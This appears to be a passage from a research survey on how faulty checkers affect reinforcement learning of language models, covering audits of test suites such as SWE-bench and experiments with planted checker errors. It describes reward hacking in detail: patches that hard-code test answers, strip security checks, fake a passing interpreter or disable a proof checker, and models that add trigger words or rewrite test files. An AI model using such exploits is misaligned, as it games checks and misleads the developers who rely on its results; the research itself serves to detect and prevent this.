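| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
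| Basic correction, all accepted outputs audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Basic correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

All five trained models look nearly perfect when judged by reward alone. A quarter of the audits, about 72 per run with the projected method, gave almost all of the benefit. The projection made little difference to the final results, but it sped up learning. With full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% with the basic correction.

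The experiment's setup favoured audits. The model had only one obvious way to cheat, which the fine-tuning had deliberately taught it, and the audit labels were exact because they came from a program that compared all 12 digits. Anyone with such a program could use it as the checker. Audits are more useful when the better test is impractical to run on every output, as when an expert has to read the work.

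### Random errors

Another line of theory reaches more reassuring conclusions by assuming that the checker's errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, suppose that the checker accepts each correct output with one fixed probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and each wrong output with another, the false positive rate (FPR). The outcome then depends on the sign of

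$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

This follows from the way GRPO computes advantages. Correct outputs receive an average reward of TPR, and wrong ones receive an average of FPR. The average advantage of correct outputs therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong outputs disappear over training. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts without learning, and if $J$ is negative, wrong outputs replace correct ones. The paper calls this "rate, not fate" because, among checkers with a positive $J$, the error rate changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

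That conclusion holds only when training has no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles at an accuracy between the reference model's and perfect accuracy. Checker errors weaken the reward's effect, so in this case they can lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, without such a penalty on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped a test suite's verdicts at set rates and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

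| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change occurs at zero, as the theory predicts. The claim about the final outcome is less certain, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still well behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

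In the two rows with $J$ = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The $\sigma$ in the formula can explain this. When about 87% of outputs are wrong, as they were at the start, accepting 70% of the wrong outputs gives the rewards a $\sigma$ of about 0.44, while rejecting 70% of the correct ones gives about 0.19. For the same $J$, the difference in advantage is therefore less than half as large when the errors are false positives.

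Other experiments showed limits to the sign rule even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for randomly selected questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

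Cai and colleagues start from nearly the same model of errors and try to undo their effect. With $\rho^+$ for the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false negative rate, their backward correction replaces the checker's reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones. An accepted output then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The corrected reward is right on average, since a correct output averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong output averages 0. But the method requires knowing both error rates, and when their sum is close to 1, the small denominator makes the rewards vary widely.

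The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives every accepted output a weight of $\rho^-$ and every rejected output a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct outputs then receive an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones receive −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong outputs less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

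Neither correction works if it is applied before GRPO normalizes the rewards. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of a pass-or-fail reward, so the advantages are the same as they would be without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update.

They estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. For all four models they tried, the forward correction gave higher average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than plain rule-based rewards did. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 43.1% with the correction and 41.1% without it.

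Both papers assume that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the output is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can violate this, and they tested one violation by making false negatives much more common for some answer formats than for others. Training without a correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. But the false positive rate was the same for every format, so the model could not learn to favor a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepted more often.

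This assumption accounts for the difference from Moya and colleagues' results. In the one-logit example, the checker accepts every correct answer and 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of wrong ones, so $J$ starts at 0.625 and Rad and colleagues' rule predicts that errors will die out. $J$ stays positive throughout, at about 0.63, 0.20 and 0.03 for the three points in the example's table, yet correct answers eventually become rarer because the checker always accepts one wrong answer and never accepts the other. Cai and colleagues' corrections wouldn't help, because they depend only on the verdict and the error rates, so a correct answer and an accepted error would still get the same value. Experiments with planted errors can test whether this kind of pattern matters as much in practice.

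### Correctness as a fixed label

All of these models take correctness as given. Moya, Rad, Cai and their colleagues give each output a fixed label, correct or wrong, while Skalse and colleagues use a fixed true reward. None of the models includes the cause of an error. A program that prints every number from 0 to 999 and one that returns the middle element both belong to $H$, although the first exploits an unsound checker and the second passes because the checks are insufficient. Every formula above would treat the two programs alike if they were equally common and affected the model's parameters in the same way. The theory can therefore be used to predict when an accepted error will spread, but not to decide whether to repair the checker's code or add tests.

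These results apply less well when the user's intent can't be checked. Skalse and colleagues consider a reward for a narrow task as a proxy for a person's broader values and conclude that such a pair will always be hackable, but they have to represent those values as a reward function fixed in advance. The audit correction also requires somebody who can look at an output and report the right label. In the example of the program that silently drops missing sensor readings, an auditor who worked from the written task could make such programs more common, while one who knew that the user wanted a warning would make them rarer. The theorem applies equally to both auditors, so it is useful only after somebody has decided what the user wanted.

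## Audits of checkers before training

An auditor can look for a checker's errors before a model trains against it. The auditor collects outputs that are probably wrong, runs the checker on them, and compares its verdicts with a more reliable standard. That standard can be a stricter checker, a reference solution, or a label the auditor knows is correct because of how they built the output.

### Fuzzing small checkers

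Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. Ray, whose Python checker illustrated the repair test, also fuzzed checkers for mathematics answers and tool calls. A tool call is a message, usually in a structured text format called JSON, that a model outputs to make other software do something, such as send an email.

Ray wrote simple tasks with known answers and altered the outputs in set ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer or naming the wrong tool. Each output was labeled correct or incorrect. Ray ran every output through a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter version of it. Any wrong output that only the buggy checker accepted pointed to something that needed fixing.

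| Checker | Planted bugs | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number anywhere in the response; needs no marked final answer; ignores contradictions; accepts nearby values | 83% |
| Tool calls | Looks only for the required keys; ignores extra fields and duplicate keys; pulls JSON out of surrounding text | 87% |
| Python functions | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text; has no time limit | 56% |

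The percentages are averages over ten runs, each with 120 wrong mathematics answers, 500 wrong tool calls and 100 wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none of them. Ray used toy workloads, planted the bugs, chose alterations that would trigger them, and trained no language model, so neither result estimates how often real checkers fail. The strict checkers are also only a proxy for correctness, as Ray acknowledges, and their perfect record covers only the generated cases.

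Ray learned more by fixing the checkers one step at a time. The mathematics checker initially accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28. Checking for contradictions removed no further errors, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the remaining 28. By the repair test, all 100 errors came from unsound code, because the checker was supposed to compare the final answer with the key but did so badly.

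The tool-call checker initially made 437 errors out of 500. Checking the tool's name left 374, checking the argument values left 187, and rejecting extra fields left 124. These three steps added missing checks. Detecting duplicate keys then left 62 errors, and requiring the message to be exactly one JSON object left none. These last two steps corrected how the checker reads a message, so about 124 of the 437 errors came from unsound code.

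Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker that people use in practice, and it accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared somewhere in the prose but not as a marked final answer. Unlike Ray's strict checker, math-verify doesn't require the marker, so accepting these answers is an error only for someone who wants the marker.

A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 cases, compared with 90 for math-verify. All 24 cases it failed to parse were wrong answers, so these failures caused no errors here, though a correct answer in the same format would presumably have been rejected too. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but Ray also reported that it parsed none of them, so this result doesn't show that it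 can detect wrong calls.

Xin measured how often checkers reject correct answers, without relying on a stricter checker, by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Any rejection therefore had to be an error. Four mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two configurations of math-verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them. In the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections.

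### Attacking test suites

Simple alterations rarely produce a wrong program that passes a real project's tests, so auditors of test suites use a language model to search for one. They usually audit SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from bug reports (called issues) in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and a gold patch, the fix that the project's developers accepted.

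Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 of these tasks, all from the projects astropy and django. For each task, the model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 of these patches, and 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

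A patch can pass because it is correct, whatever the attacker intended. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the gold patch, first as text. Five had only trivial differences. For the other 20, a second model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the scripts with both patches. Two patches matched the gold patch on every input, and 18 differed on at least one. By this measure, 11 tasks, or 22.4%, accept a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch.

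Without this comparison, the figure would have been 28.6%, which the first version of the audit reported. Gupta and Joshi and Xin both cite the older result as 28.5%.

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the gold excerpt and three times without it. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour:

| Attacker | Different on any tested input | Different on an input the issue states |
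|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, no gold excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the safer measure of error, because two good fixes may differ on inputs that the issue doesn't cover. The bottom row is closer to training, where the model doesn't see the reference fix. But neither adjustment accounts for the number of attempts, and a model in training attempts a task many more times than this attacker did. Across its three runs with the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found a differing patch for 35 of the 49 tasks.

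When Rajan withheld the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches were the gold fix. One was named "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)". If a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, which is reassuring for training on such bugs. Rajan adds that the model may have memorised some of these fixes.

Rajan also asked whether models score higher on tasks with weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap is not evidence that weak tests raise scores, because Sonnet 5.5 could hack only tasks it could also pass. When Rajan pooled three attacks and compared hackable tasks only with other passable tasks, a modest effect remained.

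### Wrong patches in training data

Attacks show what a test suite would accept, but Rajan also examined patches that test suites had already accepted, in the fine-tuning data for an open coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 attempts at software tasks, each kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests served the same purpose as a reward.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches, one per task, with the reference fixes. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one tested input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873). It judged 91 harmless because they differed only in matters such as ordering or formatting, and 18 unclear.

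One of the wrong fixes handled only the exact path that the test used. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned the answers from a hard-coded table. A third removed the HTTPS and signature-method checks from a login component.

No person labelled any of these cases. A different model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same 169 without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 cases already marked wrong and marked 32 more as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Agreement between two models from the same developer is weak support, since they may make the same mistakes. The human review of the original attack is better documented. Someone read all 25 passing patches, and counting only those the reader called genuine hacks gives 8 of 49 tasks, or 16.3%.

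The same procedure found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 patches from a second training set, R2E-Gym, and in 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are much lower than 57.8%, as expected, because the models that produced the training data were mostly trying to fix the bug, while the attacker was trying not to. Experiments are needed to determine whether training then makes the wrong fixes more common.

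### Tests that reject correct work

Tests added to strengthen a weak test suite can themselves be wrong. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the known hacks and ran each one on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Adding those tests to the reward would have penalized correct solutions. One faulty test from a related run asserted that a Django function decodes HTML, when its purpose is to encode it.

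Running the new tests was more reliable than having a language model judge them. In a run without the gold-patch check, the model reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but Rajan ran the tests and confirmed only one repair.

Experienced programmers make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

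- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that used another name failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

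OpenAI selected these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit does imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, are faulty, even though engineers had screened all of them in 2024. The selection also made the audit less likely to find tasks that accept wrong patches, because models tend to pass those. The audit supported Rajan's suspicion about memorised fixes. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch for one of the three tasks that Sonnet 4 had passed only with the gold fix.

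OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. The engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

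The benchmark's maintainers then repaired it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89, and that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Most of the faults were of types that make correct solutions fail. In 141 tasks, for example, the tests required something the instructions didn't state. The engineers classified only 34 tasks as having insufficient tests, and they discarded 33 of those because they had decided not to write new tests.

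To validate a rewritten instruction, a second engineer solved the task from the text alone, and the solution had to pass the hidden tests. This is a good way to check whether honest work fails, but it doesn't check whether wrong work passes. When Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite search queries but was a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

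Gupta and Joshi conclude from the literature that mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and test suites mostly by accepting wrong programs. The SWE-bench audits suggest that this is too simple for test suites, which can make both errors. Developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject a correct solution that differs from that change in incidental details, and can accept one that resolves only part of the issue.

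### Sorting the accepted errors

Applying the repair test to wrong outputs that passed in these audits gives this result:

| Accepted output | What would reject it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED" (Dan and colleagues) | The same tests in a clean copy of the environment | Unsound checker |
| A formal proof that switches off part of the proof checker (Rajan) | The same proof check with that part protected | Unsound checker |
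| Behaves correctly only when it finds the test's name among the running functions (Rajan) | The same test under another name | Unsound checker, arguably |
| Handles only a property called "bar", the name in the test (Rajan) | A test with a different property | Insufficient checks |
| A cache that stores nothing, where the tests cover only error handling (Dan and colleagues) | A test that stores a value and reads it back | Insufficient checks |
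| A results table with its key values missing, where the grader looks only at the row count and the minimum (Rajan) | A check on the missing values | Insufficient checks |
| A scientific map with every value multiplied by 1.34 (Rajan) | A limit on the error, once an expert chooses one | Not settled |

The patch that checks for the test's name is a borderline case. A new test would catch it, but so would the old test run under a random name, with the same inputs and expected results. This counts as an unsound checker because changes to the checker's machinery come before new checks in the repair test. Renaming the property "bar", by contrast, amounts to a new check because it changes an input to the code.

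Most of the errors in these audits come from insufficient checks. Across all the SWE-agent-LM data, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes and, for 290 of them, produced a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. Each such test is direct evidence that somebody could have added a check. For the remaining 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions, but this may only be because the tests were poor.

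Unsound checkers were rarer, at least where auditors looked for them. Rajan asked an attacker to target the grading software of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, and the only attack that succeeded was the proof that disabled its own checker. The original SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, ran its tests in the same environment the model had just used, and some models that couldn't download a software package forged one there and passed. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy before running the tests.

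None of the audits contains a clear case of intent that can't be checked. The map comes closest, because its grader tolerates a large error to allow for the standard mapping method's tendency to underestimate. Someone has to decide how much underestimation is acceptable, but a single line of code could then check for it. Rajan also found 15 passing patches that followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A test can't determine whether those patches are wrong, because that depends on whether the issue or the fix reflects what the person wanted.

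### Why the rate depends on the attacker

A checker's false positive rate depends on which wrong outputs the auditor tries. Suppose they fall into several kinds. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the wrong outputs and the checker accepts a fraction $a_k$ of that kind, the measured rate is

$$\hat\rho^+ = \sum_k w_k a_k.$$

The checker determines $a_k$, and the auditor or attacker determines $w_k$. In Ray's trial of math-verify, the checker accepted every wrong answer of one kind and none of the others. That kind made up 10 of the 60 wrong answers, so the rate was 0.17. If it had made up half of them, the rate would have been 0.5 with the same checker.

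One checker in Xin's audit accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, which matches the share of correct numbers in the sample that were 10,000 or more. An auditor who tested only smaller numbers would have reported a rate of zero.

Attackers who learn from a checker's verdicts concentrate on the outputs it accepts. Ray kept the outputs that only the buggy checkers accepted and altered them further. After one round, the share of such outputs rose to 100% from 51% for mathematics, 89% for tool calls and 53% for code, although the checkers hadn't changed. Training similarly makes accepted outputs more common, so Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate the checker errors a model will find in training. They note that nobody has measured this directly,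 but they cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one.

An audit's results depend as much on the standard of comparison as on the attacker. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each patch, one model wrote new tests from the task's instructions, kept those that the reference solution passed, and ran them on the patch. Another model then confirmed that the instructions required the tested behaviour. The audit found faults in 7.6% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written by hand to avoid weak ones.

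Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from a slightly later version of DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only after three model reviews agreed, and describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. The two audits also used different patches. Even so, the gap between their results is too large to use either number as the error rate of DeepSWE's tests.

### What a reference solution cannot reveal

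A program can behave differently from the reference solution and still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, developed the comparison method that Rajan uses. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches they studied behaved differently from the gold patch. When they inspected differing patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which only about half of the programs that failed the stricter tests were wrong.

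The opposite error, in which a wrong output matches the reference, is harder to notice. Yao and colleagues state the assumption behind their method as a chain of sets:

$$\mathcal{B}(T) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(T)$ is the behaviour the tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ is the behaviour the instructions require, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the behaviour of the reference solution. The auditor looks for requirements in $\mathcal{B}(P)$ that lie outside $\mathcal{B}(T)$, and confirms each new test by running it on the reference solution. If the instructions require something the reference solution doesn't do, a test for it fails on the reference solution, and the auditor discards the test. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

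The method also doesn't cover uncheckable intent, for a related reason. One example is the program that silently drops missing sensor readings when the user wanted a warning. If the reference solution also drops them, the two programs agree on every input, so the comparison shows no difference. If the reference gives a warning, the comparison shows a difference. But the written task doesn't mention missing readings, so the auditor can't tell whether the user needs the warning or it is just a habit of whoever wrote the reference.

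Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails, which means that the accepted set equals the specified set. The definition doesn't include the intended set, so a valid task could still reward the program that drops readings.

Yao and colleagues try to infer some unstated requirements from the behaviour of the models under test. If at least half of the models meet a requirement that the instructions don't state, they take it to be implied and fault the patches that miss it. If most models skip it, they attribute the failure to the instructions. They acknowledge that a model may understand an unstated requirement and still skip it, because rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't cover.

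## Training experiments with planted checker errors

An audit can find outputs that a checker would wrongly accept, but only training shows whether a model learns to produce them. To test this, researchers choose a task whose correct answer a program can compute, plant a known error in the checker, and train a model on the faulty reward. They also score every output with the correct checker and keep that score out of training. If two runs differ only in the planted error, any difference in their results beyond the usual variation between runs comes from that error.

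### Random and patterned errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used this design on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four attempts at each. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

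Some of the planted errors were random: the checker flipped a fixed share of its verdicts whatever the output looked like. Others were systematic, or patterned, because they depended on a feature of the output that the model could learn to produce or avoid. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on 500 fresh problems:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
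| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and patterned false negatives mostly delayed learning. "Delayed" may be too mild for OLMo's 80.0%, since that run was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. Even extreme false negatives did not prevent learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

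False positives that followed a pattern did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. All four attempts at a problem then usually earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Accepting wrong answers with the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, while accepting those with "python" led to a collapse, where accuracy fell almost to zero.

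These errors all make the checker unsound, because it was supposed to compare the final answer with the correct one and did so incorrectly.

### Why one word did more damage than another

Besides adding the rewarded word, the models changed other parts of their answers. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output, in one case giving −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

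Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$, which is a word or phrase that the checker always accepts:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would get from the correct checker. Suppose two of four outputs are correct, so each correct output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If the trigger appears in both correct outputs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong output, its conditional advantage is −1.

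They then trained OLMo3-7B separately on about 60 three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
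| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. In the run that rewarded "reason step by", the model kept repeating the prompt and gave no answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out, because correct answers spread and seldom contained them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau even if they were rare, because they spread along with correct answers. This resembles leakage in the theory of Moya and colleagues, where changes that favour correct answers also favour accepted errors.

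The checker's initial false positive rate predicts these outcomes poorly. The rate depends on how many wrong outputs contain the phrase. It was similar for "reason step by" and "to the result", yet one run ended at 0.02 and the other at 0.68. For the near-miss error, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so that the checker accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The initial error rate fell, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

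The outcome also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python", so that planted error had no effect on it. The same model collapsed under most versions of the near-miss error, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

Making the trigger less reliable reduced the damage. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, learning was slow but neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. This may be because a wrong answer with the trigger then earns 0.5 on average, while an honest attempt earns the model's accuracy, so the trigger earns more only until accuracy passes 50%. At 80%, it earns more until accuracy passes 80%. Egashira and colleagues did not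 test this explanation.

Using the correct checker on some training steps also helped. When it was used on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

The main results held across three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they all come from one type of arithmetic problem.

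### Why random errors average out

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs. If it picks them at random, every kind of wrong output gets an average reward of 0.1 while correct outputs get 1, so training favors correct outputs over every kind of mistake. If it always accepts one kind, which makes up 10% of the wrong outputs, and rejects the rest, the error rate is the same but that kind gets a reward of 1 every time. Training can then make that kind more common, which raises the error rate.

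Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random checker errors in training on short Python exercises. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the checker did not consistently misjudge the same solutions. In their main experiment, the checker sometimes reversed all its test results for a whole group of outputs. With a correct checker, Qwen3 8B's average test score rose from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, its late scores stayed within one point of that. At 30%, they were about two points lower, and at 40%, the best scores fell by about eight points.

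Gupta and Joshi cite this work as showing that training tolerates checker error rates of up to 15%. Neither 15% nor 20% is a safe threshold. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only variation between training runs, all evaluated on the same 90 validation problems.

The mathematics shows why reversing whole groups does so little harm. It turns each reward $r$ into $1 - r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

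$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At 20%, the average push still points in the right direction and has 60% of its normal size. It disappears only at 50%. (Clipping, and a penalty for answers without a code block, make the full calculation less tidy.)

Flipping individual verdicts is more harmful because it scrambles the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of them lowered the best scores of two models by about three to five points, though they ran only one or two seeds per setting.

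They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge rose. This looks like reward hacking, but there was only one run per judge, and nobody identified how the model might have exploited the judge.

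*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared a random checker error with a fixed one, using the same 1-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. Training with a correct checker raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. With a checker that tested only the answer's format, two runs reached 26.0% and 22.5%, although 97% of the outputs had the right format. By the repair test, the format checker has insufficient checks, because also comparing the answer would repair it.

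This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the error pattern from that of the error rate. Before training, about 82% of outputs were wrong and about 76% were both wrong and well formatted, so the format checker began with a false positive rate of about 93%. Hou's claim that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels the average effect of random flips is also too strong, because GRPO normalizes each group's actual rewards, including the flipped ones, and Plesner and colleagues point out that equal average rewards need not give equal average advantages. In Hou's runs with 30% flips, the model kept only 61% and 83% of the gain by step 60.

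Wrong answer keys fall between random errors and exploitable patterns. A wrong key gives the same bad reward whenever its question comes up, so the error doesn't average out, but each key rewards a different wrong answer, so the model can't learn one trick that works everywhere. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Most settings tolerated 30% wrong keys. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science but degraded at 50% on graph problems, as Llama did. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found more harm from wrong labels, and five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO. Gupta and Joshi put the average loss in that work at 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points when every label was wrong.

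### A test file that the model can rewrite

In the arithmetic experiments, the model could exploit a planted error only by changing its answer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead planted an access fault that let models alter the checker. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives two Python files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test.

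The proxy reward is 1 if the edited test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An output counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

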